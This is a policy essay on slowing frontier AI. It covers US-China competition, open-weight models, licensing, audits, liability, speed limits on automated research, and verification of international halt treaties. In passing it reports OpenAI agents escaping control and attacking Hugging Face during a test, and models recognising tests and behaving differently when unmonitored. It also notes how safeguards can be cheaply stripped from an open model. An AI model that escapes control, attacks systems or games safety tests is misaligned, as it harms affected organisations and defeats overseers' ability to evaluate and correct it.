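Amodei and Bessent both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about what the lead is for. Amodei thinks it gives American companies time to work on safety without China passing them, and that chip controls provide more of that time. Bessent sees the lead itself as the protection, so he regards any time spent on caution as a loss.

Suppose the American lead is seven months at the recent pace of progress. The table shows how long Chinese developers would take to catch up if each country changed its speed.

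| American speed | China at full speed | China at three-quarters speed | China at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 28 months | Never |

If China keeps its full speed, the lead gives the United States seven extra months for safety work, however it uses the lead. For example, 14 months at half speed would delay American progress by seven months. If chip controls hold China to three-quarters speed, the United States could spend 28 months at half speed and gain 14 extra months. Fourteen months is within the additional year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger, but far less than the many years that Eli Lifland thinks safety work needs. These speeds are invented, and recursive self-improvement could make even a short lead grow quickly.

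A country gets no extra safety from a lead it never uses to slow down. Bessent's policy makes sense if the main danger is a hostile China with better AI, but it does little to reduce the risk that an American model escapes control. Amodei's policy also has a drawback, because tighter chip controls give the United States more room to slow down but make Beijing less likely to trust an American offer to slow down together.

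### Why open-weight models complicate a halt

The House report describes how heavily American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer for the models, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use them.

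Halting training would leave all of these models in circulation, including dangerous ones. Once a user has modified and renamed a model, investigators may struggle to trace it. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

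Open-weight models also give everyone a higher starting point for further work. A company evading a halt could download one and improve it through post-training, avoiding the huge pre-training run that inspectors could most easily notice. Each new release reduces what leading companies gain by holding back a similar model. No later agreement can therefore reduce the danger below the level set by the best open-weight model, though stopping new releases would keep that level from rising.

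The House report is by two Republican committee chairmen who regard China as a strategic threat and give less attention to the benefits of cheap, adaptable models. They want the United States to develop its own open-weight models. This would reduce dependence on China but could make a halt harder by giving the world another source of such models.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, including 23 in AI. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on the state's most sensitive data and from AI agents that serve national defence or core government work (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Other technologies on the list would need an export licence. Companies must already register some transfers in advance (EconoTimes' *China Proposes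 Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026)).

The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The models that Airbnb and DoorDash downloaded would therefore stay in use.

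The commerce ministry says one aim of the list is to prevent misuse, but it mainly protects Chinese technology and state secrets, and it wouldn't slow training inside China. It could still help prevent misuse of open-weight models. If developers need a licence to publish a powerful new model abroad, Beijing might refuse one for a model that was unusually good at hacking. It could also refuse for commercial reasons, to keep the strongest models for Chinese users. American companies that now rely on free Chinese models would then have to find replacements.

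## Proposals for licensing, audits, liability and limits on pace

Each country can regulate the companies on its own territory, though it cannot control how fast its rivals develop AI. Americans have proposed four main kinds of rules: a licence before release, compulsory outside audits, stricter liability backed by insurance, and a legal limit on how fast models improve.

### Licensing models like aircraft

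In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments regulate frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Unlike the secret federal framework, the plan would limit this power to the four dangers and include protections against political favouritism.

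To certify a new airliner, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety standards apply, including special conditions for unusual features. The manufacturer then shows that the aircraft meets each standard through calculations, ground tests and test flights. FAA engineers review the results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. The factory needs a separate approval, and so does every aircraft it builds. After certification, airlines and manufacturers must report faults, and the FAA can ground a whole fleet. The FAA estimates that certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years. By comparison, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years.

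Some AI risks are also harder to test for than a weak wing. Engineers understand how metal bends and breaks, so they can calculate the greatest load a wing should ever meet and test it at one and a half times that load. Tests for hacking or virology work in a roughly similar way, because the examiner can see whether the model completes the task. A test for loss of control has to predict how a model will behave when it detects no monitoring, and models increasingly recognise tests, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. The test can also be dangerous, since the July attack began during one.

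A licence that required every developer to pass the same tests would make rushing less profitable, because a company couldn't reach customers sooner by skipping precautions. But a licence that applied only at release would not have covered OpenAI's research model. Amodei's later proposal to cover internal training and deployment would close that gap.

Critics of licensing doubt that officials know enough to run such a system. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information they need, and his company has had the same trouble with its own safety framework. He warns that a fixed list of requirements can make a company put 95% of its compliance effort into things that turn out to matter little, while omitting some of the largest risks. He therefore supported only disclosure laws in 2025, but he now thinks the dangers are definite enough for binding tests.

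An agency can borrow expertise, but aviation shows the risk. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that Boeing had withheld information about the flight-control software involved. An AI agency would need enough of its own specialists to challenge what authorised testers told it.

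A licensing agency could require developers to prove that their models are safe, so it would not need to understand the models better than the developers do. For loss of control, however, nobody yet knows what would count as adequate proof. The agency would therefore have to either refuse most frontier models, which would amount to a pause on releases, or approve them on weak evidence.

### Compulsory outside audits

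Audits require less of the government than licensing does. An outside organisation examines a company's tests, records and safeguards and reports what it finds, but it can't stop a release.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, and Illinois will require them from 2028. On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would place outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The bill would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. The lower threshold would probably cover many of the recent Claude models that SB 53 does not.

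METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what auditors might find. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next report, from August, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

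METR had also read the private version of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, with the caveat that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, but readers of the public report could not tell that the number was so close to two.

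Audits don't reduce the reward for winning a race, but they can help rivals trust each other if the auditors share their main findings.

An auditor that depends on a company for money may be reluctant to criticise it. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and after Enron collapsed Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. An AI law could create a similar board for AI auditors, or let the regulator choose the auditor and charge the company. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but few organisations could rely on donations to fund year-round examinations of every frontier developer.

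The companies have taken different positions in their lobbying. OpenAI has reportedly fought audit mandates in several states, while Anthropic helped pass the Illinois law, according to Amodei. Several OpenAI employees have publicly supported AB 1, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped that Google would support it too. OpenAI's and Google's lobbyists may still oppose it.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

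Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Hugging Face, for instance, wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Legislators could also let victims recover purely financial losses, which courts often exclude. One of California's new bills would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). That could deter carelessness, but it would also give a company a strong reason to hide an escape.

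Strict liability doesn't help when the damage is more than the company is worth. The company in the earlier example was worth $50 billion and had a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, so its expected loss was only $500 million. If the law made it buy $100 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $1 billion. The premium and the company's own expected loss would total $1.5 billion, which is 15% of the $10 billion in expected damage, up from 5%. The gain depends on the insurer checking the company's precautions and charging less when they improve.

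American nuclear power has a scheme of this kind. Each plant's operator buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, every operator pays into a shared pool. The insurance and the pool together cover roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any damage beyond that. A similar pool for AI would give each company a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, but it would cover only a small part of the damage from an engineered pandemic.

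The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested making companies pay extra damages for near misses. If a court decided that an escape like July's had one chance in 10,000 of causing $1 trillion in damage, it could award $100 million on top of the cost of repairs. A large developer can pay that, and it would have to pay again after the next escape. But nobody can calculate that probability with any confidence, and insurers without a history of claims would face the same problem. Charging developers a rough amount for these risks may still be better than charging them almost nothing, as happens now.

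Insurance would probably affect the race between AI companies more than lawsuits would, because companies pay premiums before any disaster happens. If insurers charged a company enough extra for racing, it would be financially better off slowing down, even if its rival kept going.

Strict liability would threaten developers of open-weight models most, because it would make them responsible for uses they could not prevent. A university laboratory probably couldn't buy the insurance, and researchers and small firms would lose many useful models. Lawmakers could limit strict liability to models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, which would exempt most open-weight models. For the dangerous ones, it seems fair for the developer to bear the cost of an irreversible release, since otherwise the victims would. But a Chinese developer with no American assets would pay nothing, and American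 businesses might rely on Chinese models even more.

### What would a speed limit measure?

A limit on pace would slow the race directly. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose that the government prepare for a limit in case automated AI research proves as dangerous as the companies fear, but they don't want one yet. The government would first specify which research activities posed severe risks and set a threshold for each. It would then encourage companies to move staff and chips from those activities to safety work and to spreading existing AI. The proposal's seven preparatory goals include more transparency about automated research and better verification technology. Fist and Khan leave open which activities a limit should cover.

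Several measures are available, and each has a serious weakness.

| Measure | What it captures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic used to train a model | Better methods need less of it |
| Pre-training loss | How badly the model predicts text before post-training | Ignores post-training, and a company can make it look worse |
| Combined benchmark scores | Performance on many set tasks | Says less about messy real-world work |
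| AI's share of research work | How close a company is to recursive self-improvement | Has no agreed definition |
| Division of computing power | How much goes to research, safety and customers | One job can serve several purposes |

Compute was already a doubtful basis for rules in early 2025. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were assuming progress would come from ever larger pre-training runs. Kaplan considers pre-training loss a far better guide to capability than total compute. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. If a rule held OpenAI to its old rate, a year of its present progress on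 this measure would take about seven years.

But pre-training loss can miss substantial differences in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss alone would push companies to do more of this training, which may be the more dangerous kind.

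A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit by training a capable model that scores badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones, and they would need to read the company's code and training data.

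According to the same article, even with better auditing, researchers would keep discovering more efficient training methods while the limit was in force. A company that later broke the rule could apply them all at once, and a thief could use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods too, though they think a limit on loss would be worthwhile even without this second limit.

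### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving

The most thorough attempt to measure the pace of AI development from inside a company is METR's assessment of Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI.

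For its main estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, near the start of the earlier period.

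METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A law that capped acceleration at 1.5, for example, would be hard to enforce because a company could choose a defensible method that put it under the limit.

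Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redacted material, so readers have to take one of the most worrying findings on trust. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. That seems right, since a regulator could read the evidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors.

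Access to unreleased models was essential. Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August, so an official who looked only at public products could easily have concluded that nothing had changed.

### California's pacing bill

SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, would turn one of these measures into law. It would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would cap the share they could use to build more capable systems, set a minimum for safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model in AI research. The caps would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, and the state's Office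 of Emergency Services would adjust them every quarter (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

Capping the share of computing power that companies can use for capability research could change the race more than the other proposals. In Li Gan's model, labs that race spend half their computing power on capability, so a cap well below half would slow all of them, whether or not they trusted each other. But it would favour companies with the most chips. At 20%, a company with 5 million chips could use 1 million for capability research, while one with 500,000 could use only 100,000. A company could also raise its research limit by adding chips to serve customers.

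Regulatory capture is a weaker objection to SB 27 than to a rule that slows every company equally, because the bill would slow only the five fastest and smaller companies could catch up. The greater danger may be that the sixth-fastest company speeds up while the leaders wait.

Expertise is a harder problem, because the Office of Emergency Services deals mainly with fires, floods and earthquakes but would have to decide every three months how much AI research was safe. AB 1 would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which might supply some of the missing knowledge. Courts would probably also have to decide how far California can control what a company does in a Texas data centre.

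### Do weak rules lead to strong ones?

Amodei defends the 2025 disclosure laws as a way to produce evidence about the dangers, so that legislators could then write more precise rules. California's record partly supports him. Legislators introduced AB 1 less than 15 months after Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would amend SB 53, which already has definitions, reporting duties and a responsible office.

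However, the evidence that changed their minds came from the July attack, not from SB 53, and state officials decided that the law hadn't required OpenAI to report the attack. SB 1047 would have introduced audits and a shutdown duty two years earlier. Its supporters can reasonably argue that California lost that time by starting with a weaker law, although they can't show that a stricter one would have survived in 2024.

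A weak rule does the most harm when it prevents a stronger one. For example, Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI. Voluntary rules can also prevent better ones, because companies can cite them as proof that no law is needed. Larsen and colleagues considered this risk for a voluntary limit on loss and decided that a first real standard was worth the risk because others could add to the standard.

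Waiting for a perfect law is also risky. Fist and Khan fear that unprepared politicians will respond to a crisis with a crude measure, such as a ban on data centres, which would also hold back harmless uses of AI. A modest law is good preparation if it gives a competent office access to the information it needs and the power to tighten the rules, as New York's RAISE Act partly does.

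## Proposals for an international agreement

Even a strict American law would not bind developers in China. Only an agreement between governments could do that. Proposals for such an agreement range from a ban on a few dangerous uses of AI to a worldwide halt lasting decades.

### Amodei's ladder

In his September essay, Dario Amodei set out several levels of agreement that democracies might reach with authoritarian states. According to ABC News, he thought the most feasible was a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons. A harder step would be to test models before release for cyber and biological dangers, possibly through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

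Amodei argues that slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would reduce a country's strategic advantage only slightly and could make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a country with slightly fewer missiles than its rival can still deter an attack, but a small lead in self-improving AI might grow into a large one.

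His order reflects how hard it would be to get governments to sign, rather than how hard it would be to catch them cheating. Governments would give up almost nothing by banning the use of AI to make biological weapons, because a treaty already forbids the weapons. But inspectors would need to know what people ask models on private computers to enforce the ban. Joint testing is easier to check, although it covers only the models that a country submits.

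In June, Amodei had instead proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. The September ladder doesn't require China to change its political system first, so it could start sooner.

### A draft treaty for a full halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Scher and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe companies are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce such a system, so the treaty would restrict the steps that might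 lead to it.

The first restriction is a set of compute caps.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

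The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Companies could keep running their existing models, including those far above the ban's threshold.

The second restriction is on chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so people with small clusters would struggle to carry out a banned training run. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and member countries would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

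The third restriction, on research, is the most controversial. The treaty would stop work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many hidden sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary, because better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, which 16 H100s could perform in nine days. At the sixfold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates, the same drop would take about two and a half years. A cap on compute would therefore soon stop working without a limit on research.

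The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, in which each could veto any decision. A technical body would manage inspections and adjust the thresholds. If somebody reported a secret data centre, inspectors could demand entry within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

A serious flaw in this arrangement is that a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a member can demand an inspection and the council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country would have to act on suspicion alone.

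### Force and duration

A country that broke the treaty would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, other members could sabotage its AI projects by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They could do the same to a country that had never signed. All members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action of this kind.

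That threat might work against a small state, but it is much less credible against the United States or China, because either could answer an air strike with nuclear weapons, even if it had promised not to retaliate. If one of them cheated, the practical penalty would be that the other resumed development too.

The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want to be ready for one that lasts decades. The members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but before leaving it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

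### The authors' own doubts

Scher and colleagues say that governments don't yet have the will to sign an agreement. They also list its downsides: lost benefits, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and losses for industry and investors. A treaty between only the United States and China would probably protect the world for a couple of years before another country caught up, so nearly every country with the means to build advanced AI would have to join or face pressure to stop.

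They propose to build up to the treaty in stages. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure communication channels, confidentially disclose the locations of data centres and warn each other before large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 fits an early stage of this plan, although neither leader has accepted a limit on training.

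One of their technical assumptions now looks outdated. In 2025 they thought that existing models couldn't substantially speed up progress towards superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and mostly ignore how finished models were used. They warned that this would change once AI could do much of the research itself, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests this has begun. A treaty signed now would probably have to control what companies do with the models they already have, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

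### A later pause and the way out

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises a different proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would let AI advance until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause there, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count the chips, companies would train models only in audited data centres, and researchers would work in the open.

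Plan A would give the world far more of AI's benefits than an immediate halt. But it would also leave the world full of systems as capable as the best scientists, any of which might help a cheater design a successor, so the pause would be harder to enforce than one that begins today. The plan also does little about the years before 2029.

Neither proposal settles who decides when a halt is over. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the exit rules of eight kinds of agreement, including nuclear, biological and environmental treaties, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. The rules mainly set out how a single country may leave.

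A good condition for relaxing the limits would reflect the danger and let all sides tell when it had been met. These two aims conflict. A calendar date is clear but unrelated to safety, and developers could use the months before it to prepare for a rush once the limits are relaxed. A panel of experts could judge the danger directly, but a government might disagree with the panel about how much risk to accept or which risks to count.

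Finke recommends combining them. The limits would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, set up on the first day, would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. This seems sensible, because nobody can write a good test for alignment today. But it also postpones the hardest argument until a date when some members may be eager to leave.

Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long. If an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. The draft treaty's 12-month notice period gives the remaining members longer to respond to a departure, but a government that felt threatened might cheat rather than wait.

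### What inspectors can see

Only a few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to print them. New chips are therefore fairly easy to count where they are made, although China is building its own supply chain. Taiwan's status complicates an agreement, because China doesn't recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

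Finding existing chips is harder, and the difficulty depends on how many are in one place.

| What a country might hide | Chance of finding it, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s or the equivalent | Very high, from the size of the building and its power use |
| 10,000 | Probably good for an intelligence service |
| 1,000 | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | Possibly quite low |
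| A better training method | Depends on interviews, spying and informers |

Sales records would help inspectors find some of the smaller clusters. They would help less with the smuggled chips in China.

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. If inspectors replaced a data centre's cables with slower ones, the owner could still run existing models, but large-scale training would be impractical. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Locks built into the chips might one day replace many visits, but Scher and colleagues expect secure locks to take another two to five years to develop.

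An algorithm leaves no comparable physical trace. A researcher can discover a better training method with a small computer, and a country can store the discovery until it is ready to use it. The treaty would rely on there being few people with the right skills, about 5,000 of whom do technical work at the leading AI companies. Foreign officials could interview them, auditors could sit in high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could receive asylum. These measures would make a large secret project risky to run, but they would be much less useful against ten people working on an entirely different approach to AI.

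The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes limiting electricity instead, with the United States and China capping how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. The cap would be crude, since it would also restrict services for ordinary users, and it wouldn't stop companies from training better models with the chips they have. But power stations and cooling equipment are hard to hide, so the two governments could begin with relatively little trust in each other.

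### Why the time to respond shrinks

A halt in training doesn't stop chip production. Suppose that on the first day of a halt, a secret cluster would need 48 months to match the best existing model. If the capacity available for such a cluster doubles every year, a cheater who waits two years can start with four times as much and needs only 12 months. If inspectors take 18 months to discover a secret project, they would find one started on the first day 30 months before it finished, but one started two years later would have finished six months before they found it.

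Gan models this problem. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause. Much of the follower's earlier progress came from copying the leader, and copying gets less useful as the gap closes, so a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. Both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, although this only doubles their research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years would need 5.7 months to catch up.

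Whether the follower cheats depends on what it stands to gain. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery, p, is high enough that:

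p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32%. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep p the same, which makes monitoring more expensive. The pause can hold only while each country's payoff, after monitoring costs, stays above 1.0.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than racing? |
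|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

In the main example, cooperation fails shortly before the end of the 19th month. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation could never begin. If both sides promised to do the same safety research, cooperation would be more valuable and would last about 25 months. Agreement is harder between similar rivals. From the first day, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original monitoring cost the two would never reach an agreement. Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 19 months in the main example.

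These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence about what governments want, and the results are very sensitive to them. With the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, the pause holds only between months 6 and 10, because at first the leader is too afraid of a race to carry out its threat to resume. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss, although in its simulation the leader would still reach the final milestone first. The 32% figure is enough to deter only a government that calculates the way the model assumes, and one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

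The general point is still persuasive, and it suggests slowing the growth of computing power, which would make the response time shrink more slowly too. The draft treaty lets its council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, and the cap on new gigawatts would have a similar effect. A long halt probably needs one of these limits.

### Four earlier attempts at restraint

Specialists disagree about whether arms control can work for AI, and there is some historical evidence for both views. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, finds traditional arms control ill-suited to AI and suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the joint pause that Anthropic raised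 in June as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, which still prohibited the most dangerous experiments. The pause held because it lasted only about seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and public agencies paid for most of it. Frontier AI also depends on a few laboratories, but private investors pay for them and expect a return, and solving the safety problem may take much longer than seven months.

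The biologists' pause did not restrain secret military laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, should have covered them. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, partly because it had nuclear ones and doubted that germs would be much use in war. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

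The convention failed to stop the Soviet programme because it had no inspectors, the work could be done in ordinary-looking laboratories, and Soviet leaders thought the weapons were valuable. AI also has great military value, and a small team improving algorithms would be at least as hard to detect as a weapons laboratory. The first step on Amodei's ladder could easily repeat the convention's mistake, because it would ban a use that nobody can observe. Pasechnik's defection is a good argument for offering asylum to informers.

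The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 did much better. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in less than four years. The treaty allowed 13 years of inspections, and inspectors stationed outside certain missile factories could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The treaty had only two main parties, the missiles were large and countable, and each side kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither felt defenceless. It collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

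Big data centres are a little like the missile factories, because inspectors can find them and measure what goes in and out. But a chip's purpose can change within minutes, so inspectors would have to watch from inside, which the two superpowers mostly avoided at the factories. Like the treaty, Amodei's speed limit has the advantage of letting each country keep most of its strength. A full halt would require more of each country, and China would have to accept it while it is behind.

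The most successful of the four is the Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poor ones pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they noticed unexpected emissions of one of these chemicals. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

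The draft AI treaty copies the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by reserving chips for members. This could be a strong incentive to join, since there are even fewer makers of advanced AI chips than there were of ozone-destroying chemicals. However, a secret training run can't be detected by sampling the air, as secret production of those chemicals can. Governments may also want advanced AI as a decisive weapon, which they never expected the chemicals to be. Existing models and specialised medical systems are partial substitutes for better general AI, but they wouldn't meet that military demand.

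### Who would hold the power?

The draft treaty would give the United States and China a great deal of control over other countries' AI, so people who fear that AI will concentrate power could reasonably fear the treaty as well. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, even in France or Brazil, and either could refuse for commercial reasons. Governments would keep records of who worked on AI and what they studied. Military data centres could have less strict inspections to protect their secrets.

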